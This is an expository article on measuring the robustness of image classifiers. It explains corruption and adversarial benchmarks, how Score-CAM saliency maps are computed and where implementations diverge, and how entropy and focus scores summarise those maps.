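# Saliency and feature-similarity diagnostics of robustness in image classifiers

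## What a robustness claim says and how to test it directly

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". Its robustness is how well it keeps its accuracy when pictures change in a stated way, such as through camera noise, compression, or tiny edits computed by an attacker. The direct way to measure robustness is to alter a set of labelled images and count the correct answers. Researchers often add indirect measurements from inside the classifier, called diagnostics, such as how concentrated a heat map of the important image regions stays when the picture gets worse, or how much the classifier's internal description of the picture changes. Judging these diagnostics requires knowing the results of the direct tests.

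### From pixels to a prediction

Most classifiers today are neural networks, which apply many steps of simple arithmetic using numbers learned from labelled images. A colour image is a grid of numbers, three per pixel. In a convolutional network, small filters slide over this grid, and each filter produces an activation map, a coarser grid with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers filter the maps of earlier layers. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, ends with 2,048 activation maps of 7 by 7 cells. Averaging each map gives one number, and these 2,048 numbers form the feature vector, the classifier's internal description of the image. Vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and mix information between them, also end in a feature vector.

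The last layer turns the feature vector $h$ into one raw score per class, the logit:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

$w_k$ and $b_k$ are weights that the network learned for class $k$. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. A final step, softmax, rescales the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which people read as probabilities, without changing their order.

The margin is the gap between the top two logits. If "cat" scores 7.1 and "fox" scores 5.9, the margin is 1.2, and the prediction holds until a change to the image closes that gap or lifts a third class above both. The gap between cat and fox depends on the feature vector $h$ only through $(w_{cat} - w_{fox}) \cdot h$. The feature vector can therefore move far in directions orthogonal to $w_{cat} - w_{fox}$ without changing which of the two scores higher, while a short move along $w_{fox} - w_{cat}$ can reverse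 their order.

A saliency map is a heat map that scores how much each image region contributed to a class score. Score-CAM, for instance, weights each activation map by the class score that the classifier gives when the map masks the image. In a photo of a cat on a sofa, heat on the cat's face suggests that the face drove the "cat" logit, and heat on the sofa suggests that the sofa did. The method computes the saliency map after the prediction, for a class the user chooses, so the map doesn't affect the prediction. Another method may give a different map for the same prediction.

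### Robust to what, how much, by which score

A claim that a classifier is robust is incomplete unless it specifies an alteration, a severity and a score. Small details of the alteration can change the score greatly. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested a network on heavy Gaussian noise and got 57% accuracy when they added the noise in memory. The same network got 10% on the publicly released files of the same corruption, which had been JPEG-compressed, although people can hardly see the difference between the two sets of images.

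The alterations in the literature are of three kinds. A corruption is a non-malicious degradation such as noise, blur, fog or compression, and the usual score is an average over many corruptions. An adversarial perturbation is a small change computed to make a particular classifier err, so the score is a worst case. In a natural distribution shift, the test photographs are unedited but come from a different source, such as a second attempt to collect the same dataset.

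Robustness to one family of perturbations sometimes carries over to another, and there is some theory for why. Ford and colleagues considered a linear classifier with error rate $\mu$ when Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to an image. The nearest error then lies at distance $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ from the clean image, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\mu = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, that distance is about 0.23. In CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, a typical noisy copy lies about 5.54 from the clean image. So a 1% error rate under noise implies an adversarial error more than twenty times closer to the clean image than a typical noisy copy. Real networks were near this prediction, and adversarial training (training on adversarially perturbed images) also improved accuracy under noise.

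Adversarial training did not improve accuracy in every test. Under the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier scored 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) describes earlier work in which adversarial training lowered accuracy when the data source changed, and finds conditions under which the perturbations help.

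Inferring robustness to new data sources from robustness to corruptions is even less reliable. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 classifiers for ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, under 213 conditions. They found that robustness to synthetic alterations predicted robustness to natural shifts weakly at best. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) is more hopeful, and presents a method for choosing corruptions that predict natural robustness better than the usual sets do. The strength of the prediction therefore depends heavily on which corruptions are used, and a robustness claim that doesn't name them is hard to use.

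### Accuracy on corrupted images

Write $f(x)$ for the predicted label of image $x$, $y$ for the true label, and $c_s(x)$ for the image after corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Accuracy by severity over $n$ images is

$$A_{c,s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(c_s(x_i)) = y_i]$$

where the bracket counts 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Plotting this against severity shows where a classifier gives way, which no single average does.

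Averages are what people report, though, and the standard one comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions (noise, blur, weather and digital effects) at five severities to the ImageNet validation images. Fog is harder than a change in brightness, so they divide each classifier's error rates $E$ by those of AlexNet, an old and weak network:

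$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{AlexNet}_{s,c}}$$

The mean of this over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by construction. The relative version subtracts the clean error first, so that it measures decline:

$$\text{Relative } CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (E_{s,c} - E_{clean})}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (E^{AlexNet}_{s,c} - E^{AlexNet}_{clean})}$$

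Recent papers often do not divide by AlexNet's error. For example, *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reports mean accuracy over all corruptions and severities, and relative degradation, which is the drop from clean to corrupted accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

These scores can give conflicting results for the same two classifiers, as in a hypothetical test with one corruption at one severity and a baseline that serves the same purpose as AlexNet.

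| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Drop (points) | Relative degradation | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 30 | 33.3% | 50% | 75% |
| B | 72% | 60% | 12 | 16.7% | 50% | 30% |
| Baseline | 60% | 20% | 40 | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |

A and B have the same accuracy on corrupted images and the same corruption error, but A is much more accurate on clean images. B is therefore far more robust by every measure of decline, even though A is the better choice on accuracy. Decline alone is a misleading score, because a classifier that guesses at random shows no decline when images are corrupted.

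Real networks can also do well on mCE but not on relative mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported an mCE of 76.7% for ResNet-50, much better than AlexNet's, but a relative mCE of 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet's. Most of ResNet-50's advantage on corrupted images came from its advantage on clean ones. DenseNet-121 had a higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6% against 23.9%) but a lower mCE (73.4%) and relative mCE (92.8%).

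Taori and colleagues deal with this by asking what accuracy under shift one should expect from a classifier's clean accuracy. They fit a trend $\beta$ through ordinary classifiers and define effective robustness as the excess over it:

$$\rho(f) = acc_{shifted}(f) - \beta(acc_{clean}(f))$$

They also require a useful intervention to raise shifted accuracy above that of the same classifier without it. On one test built from video frames, adversarially trained classifiers were 6.7 points above the trend on average, but the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate under shift than without the training. The training had lowered their clean accuracy so much that a poor result under shift looked good for that level.

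### Accuracy under attack, and consistency

For adversarial perturbations the score is the share of images that the classifier still gets right under the worst change within a budget $\epsilon$:

$$A_{adv}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i]$$

A budget of 4/255 typically means that no pixel value may change by more than 4 on the 0 to 255 scale. Nobody can compute the lowest accuracy under such changes exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it by running an attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the pixels in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, pulls the result back inside the budget, and repeats. A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness because a better one might have succeeded, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. Ford and colleagues examined several published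 defences that had only disrupted the gradients PGD follows. None of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, so testing with such noise would have exposed the problem with little compute.

Running the tests side by side is sensible. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), for example, reports separate accuracies for medical images on a clean test set, on a corrupted test set, and under AutoAttack, a strong ensemble of attacks.

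Prediction consistency drops the true label and compares the classifier with itself:

$$C_{c,s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(c_s(x_i)) = f(x_i)]$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich measured something similar on short sequences in which each frame differs slightly from the last. When the sequence slowly rescaled the image, ResNet-18 changed its top label between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

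A more accurate classifier can be less consistent. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that under Gaussian noise the transformer DeiT-B was more accurate than an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, but less often kept the label it had given the clean image.

For example, suppose classifier P gets 85 of 100 clean images right and 70 of those right after noise. It changes its label on the other 30, so its consistency is 70%. Classifier Q gets 75 clean images right and 65 of those right after noise, and it repeats its wrong label on 15 of the images it had misclassified. Its consistency is 80%, partly because it repeats its mistakes. Consistency is therefore a poor substitute for accuracy, though it is a fair warning sign when no labels exist.

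### What the benchmarks still measure

Shen and colleagues also checked how much of the range of visual damage, from an untouched image to an unrecognisable one, ImageNet-C covers. It covers 43.6% of the range for Gaussian noise, with almost nothing in the milder half, and 33.3% for motion blur. Testing noise across the whole range reversed the order of two classifiers.

Overlap between training and test is a worse problem. Developers apply alterations called augmentations to training images so that the classifier learns to tolerate them. Good practice is to keep the test corruptions out of the augmentations, but Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that leaving out the exact corruption is not enough. Overlaying shifted copies of an image produces something much like motion blur, and classifiers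 trained on such images did better on motion blur without having seen it. Across 512 augmentation schemes, error on a test corruption tended to rise with its distance from the nearest training augmentation, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

ImageNet-C̄ is a set of corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C and to be about as hard for an ordinary classifier. Patch Gaussian, an augmentation that adds noise in square patches, cut the error on ImageNet-C from 58.1% to 49.3%, but on ImageNet-C̄ only from 57.7% to 56.6%. AugMix, which blends several common transforms, kept more of its gain, with errors of 49.2% on ImageNet-C and 52.4% on ImageNet-C̄. So some of the improvement carried over to the new corruptions, and how much depended on the method.

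Large training sets make the overlap almost unavoidable. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that LAION, a huge collection of web images, already contains noisy, blurred and heavily compressed pictures. A classifier trained on it has probably already seen most of the kinds of distortion in ImageNet-C, and scores on ImageNet-C have levelled off near the top. Their replacement uses six deliberately strange distortions, including mosaics of other photographs and images covered in stickers. The best classifier they list scored 67.5% on it, a ResNet-50 scored 19.9%, and the best human observer scored 55.2%.

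Among 40 classifiers that did reasonably well on ImageNet-C, the rank agreement between ImageNet-C and LAION-C was 0.66 (Kendall's tau), so the two benchmarks order roughly one pair of classifiers in six differently. Part of the argument that LAION-C's distortions are unfamiliar is that they are hard, which is weak evidence by itself, but LAION-C images were also further from LAION than ImageNet-C images were in a feature-based comparison. It is unclear how well resistance to distortions such as stickers predicts performance on a foggy road.

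The older benchmarks remain in use. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tests on a 100,000-image sample of ImageNet-C with 19 corruptions, and the 2026 work on sparse fine-tuning uses versions of the original 15 corruptions for smaller images. Interpreting a corruption score from 2025 or 2026 therefore requires knowing what data the classifier was trained on, which was not necessary in 2019.

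### Why people reach for diagnostics

All of these tests measure outcomes without explaining them. At the highest sticker level of LAION-C, the patches hide about 92% of the object, yet some classifiers still name it correctly. Li and colleagues suspect that these classifiers use the remaining background. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish a classifier that recognises a bird from one that recognises the sky behind it. Much of the appeal of saliency maps is that they seem able to make this distinction.

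These diagnostics are also practical because they work on unlabeled images, such as those from a camera in the field, where developers can't compute accuracy. Anyone with access to the network can compute a saliency map or feature vector for each image. Developers can then check whether the map stays concentrated under noise, or use cosine similarity to check whether the feature vectors of the clean and altered images still point the same way. Researchers have used this kind of evidence to support published claims, including one from 2026 about a deepfake detector.

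Like these diagnostics, prediction consistency needs no labels, but it measures the classifier's answers directly rather than something upstream of them. It also takes less compute than most saliency maps. Any diagnostic has to improve on it. A diagnostic would add evidence to the direct tests if, among classifiers with the same clean accuracy, it identified the ones that fail on an alteration nobody had tried yet, or if it showed that a classifier scored well for a bad reason. If it only rises and falls with clean accuracy or consistency, it adds nothing to those measurements.

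## Computing a Score-CAM saliency map

The Score-CAM step that converts class scores into weights largely determines how concentrated the saliency map looks. Anyone who judges robustness by how concentrated the map stays therefore needs to know the settings that produced it.

### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Score-CAM belongs to a family of methods called class activation mapping, or CAM. Each method adds up the activation maps of one late layer, with its own weight for each map. Write $A_j$ for the $j$-th activation map and $k$ for the class to explain:

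$$L_k = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_j \alpha_j A_j\Big)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which keeps only the regions that count in favour of the class. The resulting map has one value per grid cell, and software enlarges it to the size of the image and displays it as a heatmap. The methods differ in how they choose the weights $\alpha_j$.

Grad-CAM, one of the most popular, takes them from gradients. The gradient of the logit $z_k$ with respect to one cell of a map is the rate at which the logit would change if that cell's value rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages this over the $m$ cells of the map:

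$$\alpha_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{u=1}^{m}\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial A_j(u)}$$

In ResNet-50, only averaging and the last layer follow the final activation maps, so the gradient in each of a map's 49 cells is the last layer's weight for that map and class, divided by 49. This gradient is the same for every image, so any change that noise causes in a Grad-CAM map of this layer comes from the activation maps.

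Wang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Score-CAM* that gradients are a poor guide to importance. Gradients can be noisy, and they vanish where the network's response is flat. They also describe the effect of a tiny change, which may differ from a region's total contribution. In one example, the researchers masked a photo with each of three activation maps. The map with the highest Grad-CAM weight, 0.035, raised the class score less than the maps with weights of 0.027 and 0.021. They picked this single image to make their point, but it shows that Grad-CAM weights can rank maps in the wrong order.

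### The steps of Score-CAM

Score-CAM replaces the gradient with a masking experiment on each activation map, in six steps.

1. Run the image $x$ through the network and keep the activation maps $A_1, \dots, A_N$ of the chosen layer.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the image, giving $U_j$, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1:

$$M_j = \frac{U_j - \min U_j}{\max U_j - \min U_j}$$

3. Multiply the image by $M_j$ pixel by pixel. The image stays visible where the map was active and fades out elsewhere.
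4. Run the masked image through the network and subtract the class score of a baseline image $x_b$, which Wang and colleagues set to all zeros:

$$S_j = z_k(x \odot M_j) - z_k(x_b)$$

5. Turn these gains into weights that sum to one, using softmax over the maps:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{S_j}}{\sum_i e^{S_i}}$$

6. Add up the original activation maps with these weights and keep the positive part, as in the formula for $L_k$.

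Score-CAM uses rescaled activation maps as masks but the original maps in the final weighted sum. After rescaling, a map that peaks at 0.01 gives as strong a mask as one that peaks at 10, so a barely active map can get a high weight. It still adds little to the saliency map, because its original values are small.

Softmax weights are also always positive, so an activation map whose mask lowers the class score still adds slightly to the saliency map instead of subtracting from it. In most convolutional networks, the activation maps have already passed through a ReLU and contain no negative values either. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) point out in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* that the final ReLU in Score-CAM then has no effect.

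Score-CAM takes a lot of computation because it needs one forward pass per activation map. One saliency map from the last layer of ResNet-50 takes 2,048 passes on masked images, plus one to get the activation maps. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and one backward pass. Score-CAM maps for a clean photo and five severities of one corruption take about 12,300 passes, whereas checking prediction consistency on the same six images takes six. Computing one Score-CAM map for each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes over 100 million passes.

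### An example with three activation maps

Suppose a photo shows a cat on a sofa, and the layer has three activation maps on a grid of four cells, which cover the cat's face, its body, the sofa and the wall. The first map has the value 4 on the face, the second has 4 on the body, and the third has 4 on the sofa. All three are 0 elsewhere. The "cat" logit is 1 for the baseline image, 6 when only the face is visible, 3 when only the body is visible and 2 when only the sofa is visible, so the gains over the baseline are 5, 2 and 1.

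The exponentials of the gains are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 158.5. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The final map has values of 3.74 on the face, 0.19 on the body, 0.07 on the sofa and 0 on the wall.

Now suppose we compute the gains from the same network's probabilities instead of its logits and get 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The weights become 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21. The three regions rank the same, but the sofa now has a fifth of the total weight instead of a fiftieth.

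| Rule for the weights | Face | Body | Sofa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over logit gains (5, 2, 1) | 94% | 5% | 2% |
| Softmax over logit gains, all logits halved | 74% | 16% | 10% |
| Softmax over logit gains, all logits doubled | 99.7% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| Softmax over probability gains (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| Probabilities as weights, no softmax (0.92, 0.52, 0.12) | 59% | 33% | 8% |

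### Logit or probability

The published description of Score-CAM is inconsistent about which score to use. Wang and colleagues define the network's output as a probability distribution over classes, but they call the class score a logit in their algorithm. Their discussion of "post-softmax" values could refer to softmax over classes or over activation maps. In their example photo of a dog and a cat, the saliency map for the cat highlighted only the cat when the weights were softmax values, but both animals when the weights were raw logits.

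The logit is a better score than the probability because it lets the softmax weights differ more between maps. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so two probability gains can differ by at most 1, and the largest softmax weight can be at most $e \approx 2.7$ times the smallest. With the 2,048 maps of ResNet-50, no single map can get more than 0.13% of the weight, compared with 0.05% if all weights were equal. The result is close to a plain average of the activation maps, whatever class the user picks. Logit gains have no such limit, and a map whose gain is 10 above all the others gets about 91% of the weight.

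Score-CAM implementations also differ in how they weight the maps, so two papers that report using the method may have done quite different calculations. The repository that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) published as *Score CAM* links to several other implementations, including those in the libraries pytorch-grad-cam and InterpretDL. In a copy of pytorch-grad-cam's file *score cam*, the code applies softmax over the maps to the network's outputs for the chosen class. Most PyTorch classifiers return logits, but if a classifier has softmax built into its last layer, it returns probabilities, and the same code gives nearly equal weights without any warning. InterpretDL instead multiplies each map by the class probability, with no softmax over the maps and no baseline.

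Implementations also differ in how they handle constant maps, such as the all-zero map of an inactive filter. Rescaling such a map divides zero by zero. InterpretDL checks for constant maps and leaves them unchanged. The copy of pytorch-grad-cam's file has no such check, so one inactive filter would make every weight undefined.

Using logits makes the map's concentration depend on their scale, which matters for any claim based on concentration. Doubling all of a classifier's logits changes neither its predictions nor its accuracy on clean and altered images, but it makes the map much more concentrated, as the table shows. Two equally robust classifiers can therefore have Score-CAM maps of different sharpness because their logits are on different scales. Sharpness can also change within one classifier. If noise halves the score gains without changing which region matters most, the share of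 heat on the face falls from 94% to 74%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that noise in the map may indicate how well a network classifies. They show a map from a VGG-16 network (an older convolutional network with 16 layers) with 22.0% accuracy, and a more focused map after fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 90.1%. Fine-tuning usually makes a network more confident too, so larger gaps between its logits may explain part of the change. One pair of maps can't separate this effect from that of better accuracy.

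### Class, layer, baseline and rescaling

The user must choose which class to explain. InterpretDL defaults to the predicted class, which requires no labels. But altering an image can change the prediction, for example from "cat" to "fox" under noise, and the maps for the clean and altered images then explain different classes. Using the class predicted for the clean image in both maps avoids this. The true class is useful for studying errors. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a network classified a photo labelled "bicycle" as "person", and comparing the maps for the two classes showed that the rider had caused the error.

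Score-CAM works on any convolutional layer but is usually applied to the last one, where the activation maps respond to whole objects and their parts. An earlier layer has a finer grid and often fewer maps, so it needs fewer forward passes, but its filters respond to edges and textures that many classes share. In ResNet-50, each cell of the last 7 by 7 grid covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels once the map is enlarged, so the highlighted region around a small object can't be much narrower than that.

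The baseline image does not affect the weights. Its score is the same for every activation map, so it adds the same constant to every exponent, and softmax cancels it. The copy of pytorch-grad-cam's file leaves out the subtraction and gets identical weights. The value to which the masked pixels fade does have an effect. Standard preprocessing subtracts the average colour of the training images, so a pixel multiplied by zero after that step becomes that average colour, while masking before preprocessing would turn it black. Fading to a blurred copy of the image instead could avoid some artificial edges, but it would leave coarse information about the object visible.

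Multiplying a noisy image by the mask $M_j$ fades the noise along with the picture, so the masked image is less noisy than the unmasked one outside the active region. On a noisy photo, Score-CAM therefore partly measures how the classifier would respond if some of the noise were removed.

Final rescaling is the easiest choice to overlook because software often does it for display. Dividing the map by its maximum leaves each cell's share of the heat unchanged, but subtracting the minimum first changes it. For example, four cells with values of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the heat. After the minimum is subtracted, they have 50%, 33%, 17% and 0%, so any measure of concentration, such as saliency entropy, will change. The final rescaling is switched off in InterpretDL's code, so its maps are not directly comparable with those from a tool that subtracts the minimum.

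### Patch tokens in vision transformers

A vision transformer produces tokens instead of convolutional activation maps. It has one token, a vector, for each image patch, plus a class token that often supplies the final feature vector. To apply Score-CAM, the user drops the class token and arranges the patch tokens in a grid that matches the positions of the patches in the image. A 224 by 224 image with patches of 16 by 16 pixels gives a 14 by 14 grid. Each token dimension then serves as one activation map, so a base-size transformer with 768 dimensions per token needs 768 masked passes.

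Token values can be negative, unlike maps after a ReLU, so the last ReLU in Score-CAM now has an effect. The choice of layer also matters, because if the classifier uses only the class token, the patch tokens from the last block don't affect the prediction. Grad-CAM gives an empty map there because all the gradients are zero. Score-CAM still gives a nonzero map, because its weights come from masking the image and don't depend on whether the network uses those tokens. It is safer to take the patch tokens from an earlier point, where they can still affect the class token.

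Some transformers also have a few patch tokens with unusually large norms (vector lengths). In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2% of the tokens in the largest DINOv2 model, a transformer trained on images without labels, had norms roughly ten times those of the rest. These tokens were mostly in uniform background, where a patch looks like its neighbours and adds little information.

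Darcet and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on single tokens to find out what information the tokens contained. The classifiers predicted a token's position in the image less accurately from high-norm tokens (22.8%) than from normal ones (41.7%), but they predicted the image's class more accurately. On a dataset of aircraft types, accuracy was 79.1% from one high-norm token and 17.1% from one normal token. On ImageNet the gap was much smaller, at 69.0% and 65.8%. They interpret this as evidence that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

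This is a serious problem for Score-CAM because its final sum uses the original token values, so a token with extreme values on a bare wall can dominate the map. Heat there would reveal little about the wall's pixels, since the token mostly holds information from elsewhere. The map would also look very concentrated, and a concentration measure would give it a high score.

Darcet and colleagues removed the effect by training with a few extra tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch and which the model can use for storage. One register was enough to clear the visible artefacts. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 84.7% for DeiT-III, a transformer trained on labels, and rose from 84.3% to 84.8% for DINOv2. Retraining may not be necessary. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the high-norm tokens to a small set of neurons and adds registers to trained models at inference,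 with performance comparable to models trained with registers.

It is not fully clear which models need this. Darcet and colleagues saw high-norm tokens only in the three largest of six sizes of DINOv2. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the work on more models and found such tokens in small ones too, including the small version of DeiT-III. The base version of OpenCLIP, which learns from images paired with text, had about as many as a much larger version, or more. Odd bright spots in a transformer's attention map, which shows how strongly the class token draws on each patch, did not always coincide with high-norm tokens. Plotting the token norms on the same grid as the saliency map is a simple way to check for these tokens without relying on the model's size or name.

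### Average drop, average increase and Fake-CAM

Wang and colleagues judged their maps mainly by what happens to the classifier's confidence when it gets only the highlighted part of the image. Let $p_i$ be the confidence in the chosen class for the whole image $i$, and $q_i$ the confidence after multiplying the image by its saliency map. Over $n$ images:

$$\text{Average drop} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\max(0,\ p_i - q_i)}{p_i} \qquad \text{Average increase} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[q_i > p_i]$$

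If confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the drop for that image is 25%. If confidence rises, the drop is zero and the image counts towards the average increase. A good map is assumed to keep what the classifier needs, so it should have a low drop and a high increase.

On 2,000 ImageNet images and VGG-16, Score-CAM had an average drop of 31.5% and an average increase of 30.6%, compared with 47.8% and 19.6% for Grad-CAM. Score-CAM also did better, though by smaller margins, when the researchers deleted or restored pixels in order of saliency and tracked the class probability. They also report that the map changes when they randomise the network's weights, as it should.

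Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, used a fake method to expose a weakness in average drop and average increase. Fake-CAM gives every image the same map, which is 1 everywhere except in the top-left corner, where it is 0. Multiplying an image by this map leaves it almost unchanged, so confidence barely changes. On VGG-16 and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, Fake-CAM had an average drop of 0.15%, against 26.13% for Score-CAM, and an average increase of 45.51%, against 24.75%. It had the lowest average drop on all six networks they tested, although Score-CAM had a higher average increase on two of them.

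The objection is strong against average drop as Poppi and colleagues compute it, because a map can score well by covering the whole image. It is weaker against the original comparison, in which Wang and colleagues muted half of the pixels before measuring confidence, because a constant map gives no basis for choosing which half to keep. Fake-CAM also did poorly on tests that delete and restore pixels. On VGG-16, deleting pixels in Fake-CAM's order gave an area under the probability curve of 32.87, compared with 9.52 for Score-CAM's order (lower is better).

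Poppi and colleagues propose a combined score that also includes how much heat a map contains and how stable the map is when the method runs again on the masked image. Fake-CAM gets 0.01 out of 100 on it, and Score-CAM gets 81.66 on VGG-16. In their measurements, Score-CAM's maps contained about twice as much heat on ResNet-50 as on VGG-16 (42.05 against 20.27), so a difference in concentration between two architectures may come from the architectures themselves.

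### Heat on regions the classifier cannot use

Taimeskhanov and colleagues ran a stricter test, in which part of the correct answer was known in advance. They built a network like VGG-16 and permanently set to zero the weights connecting the lower 9 of the 14 rows in its last activation maps to the rest of the network, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect any prediction. The network still learned ImageNet reasonably well, reaching 66.5% accuracy, compared with 71.5% for the same network without this change.

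The researchers then made two sets of 100 images, each image showing two animals of the same kind, one in the usable part and one mostly in the dead part. A correct saliency map has no heat on the dead part, so they measured the norm of the heat there as a share of the norm of the whole map. The share was 19.9% on one set and 18.5% on the other for Score-CAM, and 22.7% and 21.6% for Grad-CAM. A map with equal heat everywhere would score 49%, so both methods clearly distinguished the two parts, but they still put visible heat on an animal that had no effect on the prediction.

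This happens because Score-CAM gives each activation map a single weight. Suppose a map is active on both animals. Masking the image with it leaves both visible, so the upper animal raises the class score and the whole map gets a high weight, including the cells over the lower animal. Grad-CAM has the same flaw because it averages the gradient over all cells. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a version of this for Grad-CAM on a simple network with random weights. With more than 20 filters, the expected heat is positive wherever the image isn't blank, even in a half that the network ignores.

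HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead of the average gradient, put no heat on the unusable part of the image. But its enlarged map was empty over 61% of the image, when only 24% was unusable. Each cell of a late activation map depends on a wide area of pixels, so blocking a row of cells does not block exactly the pixels shown beneath it.

It is unknown how often Score-CAM highlights regions that don't affect the output of an ordinary classifier, which isn't built to ignore part of the image. This error is most likely when several regions activate the same filters, as in a photo of a flock of birds or a background with the same texture as the object. Covering the highlighted region and measuring the change in the logit checks a single image directly. This takes one forward pass and can show that the classifier doesn't depend on that region.

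## Reducing a saliency map to one number: entropy, sparsity and focus

A Score-CAM map from the last layer of ResNet-50 has 49 values, and a robustness study may produce thousands of maps, so researchers usually summarise each map in one number. Saliency entropy and the Gini index measure how concentrated the heat is, using only the map. Two other scores, both called "focus", measure whether the heat is in the right place. Object focus requires an outline or a box around the object in every image, while the mosaic Focus score requires only class labels.

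### Saliency entropy and effective area

Let $s_i$ be the heat in cell $i$ of a map with $N$ cells, none of them negative. Saliency entropy rescales the map to sum to one and then takes the Shannon entropy of the shares:

$$p_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j} \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \ln p_i$$

Cells with no heat add nothing to the sum. The entropy is 0 when one cell has all the heat and reaches its maximum, $\ln N$, when every cell has the same amount. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) calls this quantity "entropy-complexity" and warns that it may not match what people mean by a complex explanation.

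The exponential of the entropy, $e^H$, is easier to interpret than $H$ because it is the map's effective area, the number of equally salient cells that would have the same entropy.

Take a map of four cells with values 7, 1, 1 and 1. The shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so

$$H = -0.7\ln 0.7 - 3 \times 0.1 \ln 0.1 = 0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94$$

The map's entropy is 0.94, out of a maximum of $\ln 4 = 1.39$. Its effective area is therefore $e^{0.94}$, or about 2.6 cells, although most people would say it has one hot cell. The three cool cells have 30% of the heat but contribute nearly three quarters of the entropy.

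### How preparing the map changes its entropy

Subtracting the minimum, as display software often does, turns a map with values 7, 1, 1, 1 into 6, 0, 0, 0, which has an entropy of 0. The table shows the effect of this and two other choices on the same map.

| Preparation | Entropy | Ceiling | Entropy ÷ ceiling | Effective area as share of map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, natural logarithm | 0.94 | 1.39 | 0.68 | 64% |
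| None, logarithm to base 2 | 1.36 | 2.00 | 0.68 | 64% |
| Minimum subtracted | 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 25% |
| Each cell enlarged to 112 by 112 pixels | 10.38 | 10.82 | 0.96 | 64% |

Subtracting the minimum has an even larger effect on bigger maps. If one cell of a 7 by 7 map has the value 10 and the other 48 have the value 1, the effective area is 39 cells before the subtraction and one cell after it. So a faint, uniform background can dominate the entropy or have no effect on it, depending on a display setting. This matters for robustness because noise in an image could well add such a background.

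The base of the logarithm only changes the unit of entropy, which is nats for the natural logarithm and bits for base 2. Dividing the entropy by its maximum removes the unit and gives a number between 0 and 1. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods for models that combine several kinds of input, describes the same division for attention weights, to compare configurations of different sizes.

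Dividing by the ceiling does not correct for enlargement. Splitting every cell into $k$ equal pixels adds $\ln k$ to both the entropy and the ceiling, which pushes their ratio towards 1. A 7 by 7 map with all its heat in one cell has an entropy of 0, the minimum, but splitting its cells to reach 224 by 224 pixels raises the entropy to 64% of the ceiling. Software usually enlarges maps with bilinear interpolation, which also blends neighbouring cells. A single hot cell away from the edge then becomes a smooth bump with an effective area of about 2.7 cells, and the ratio rises to 73%.

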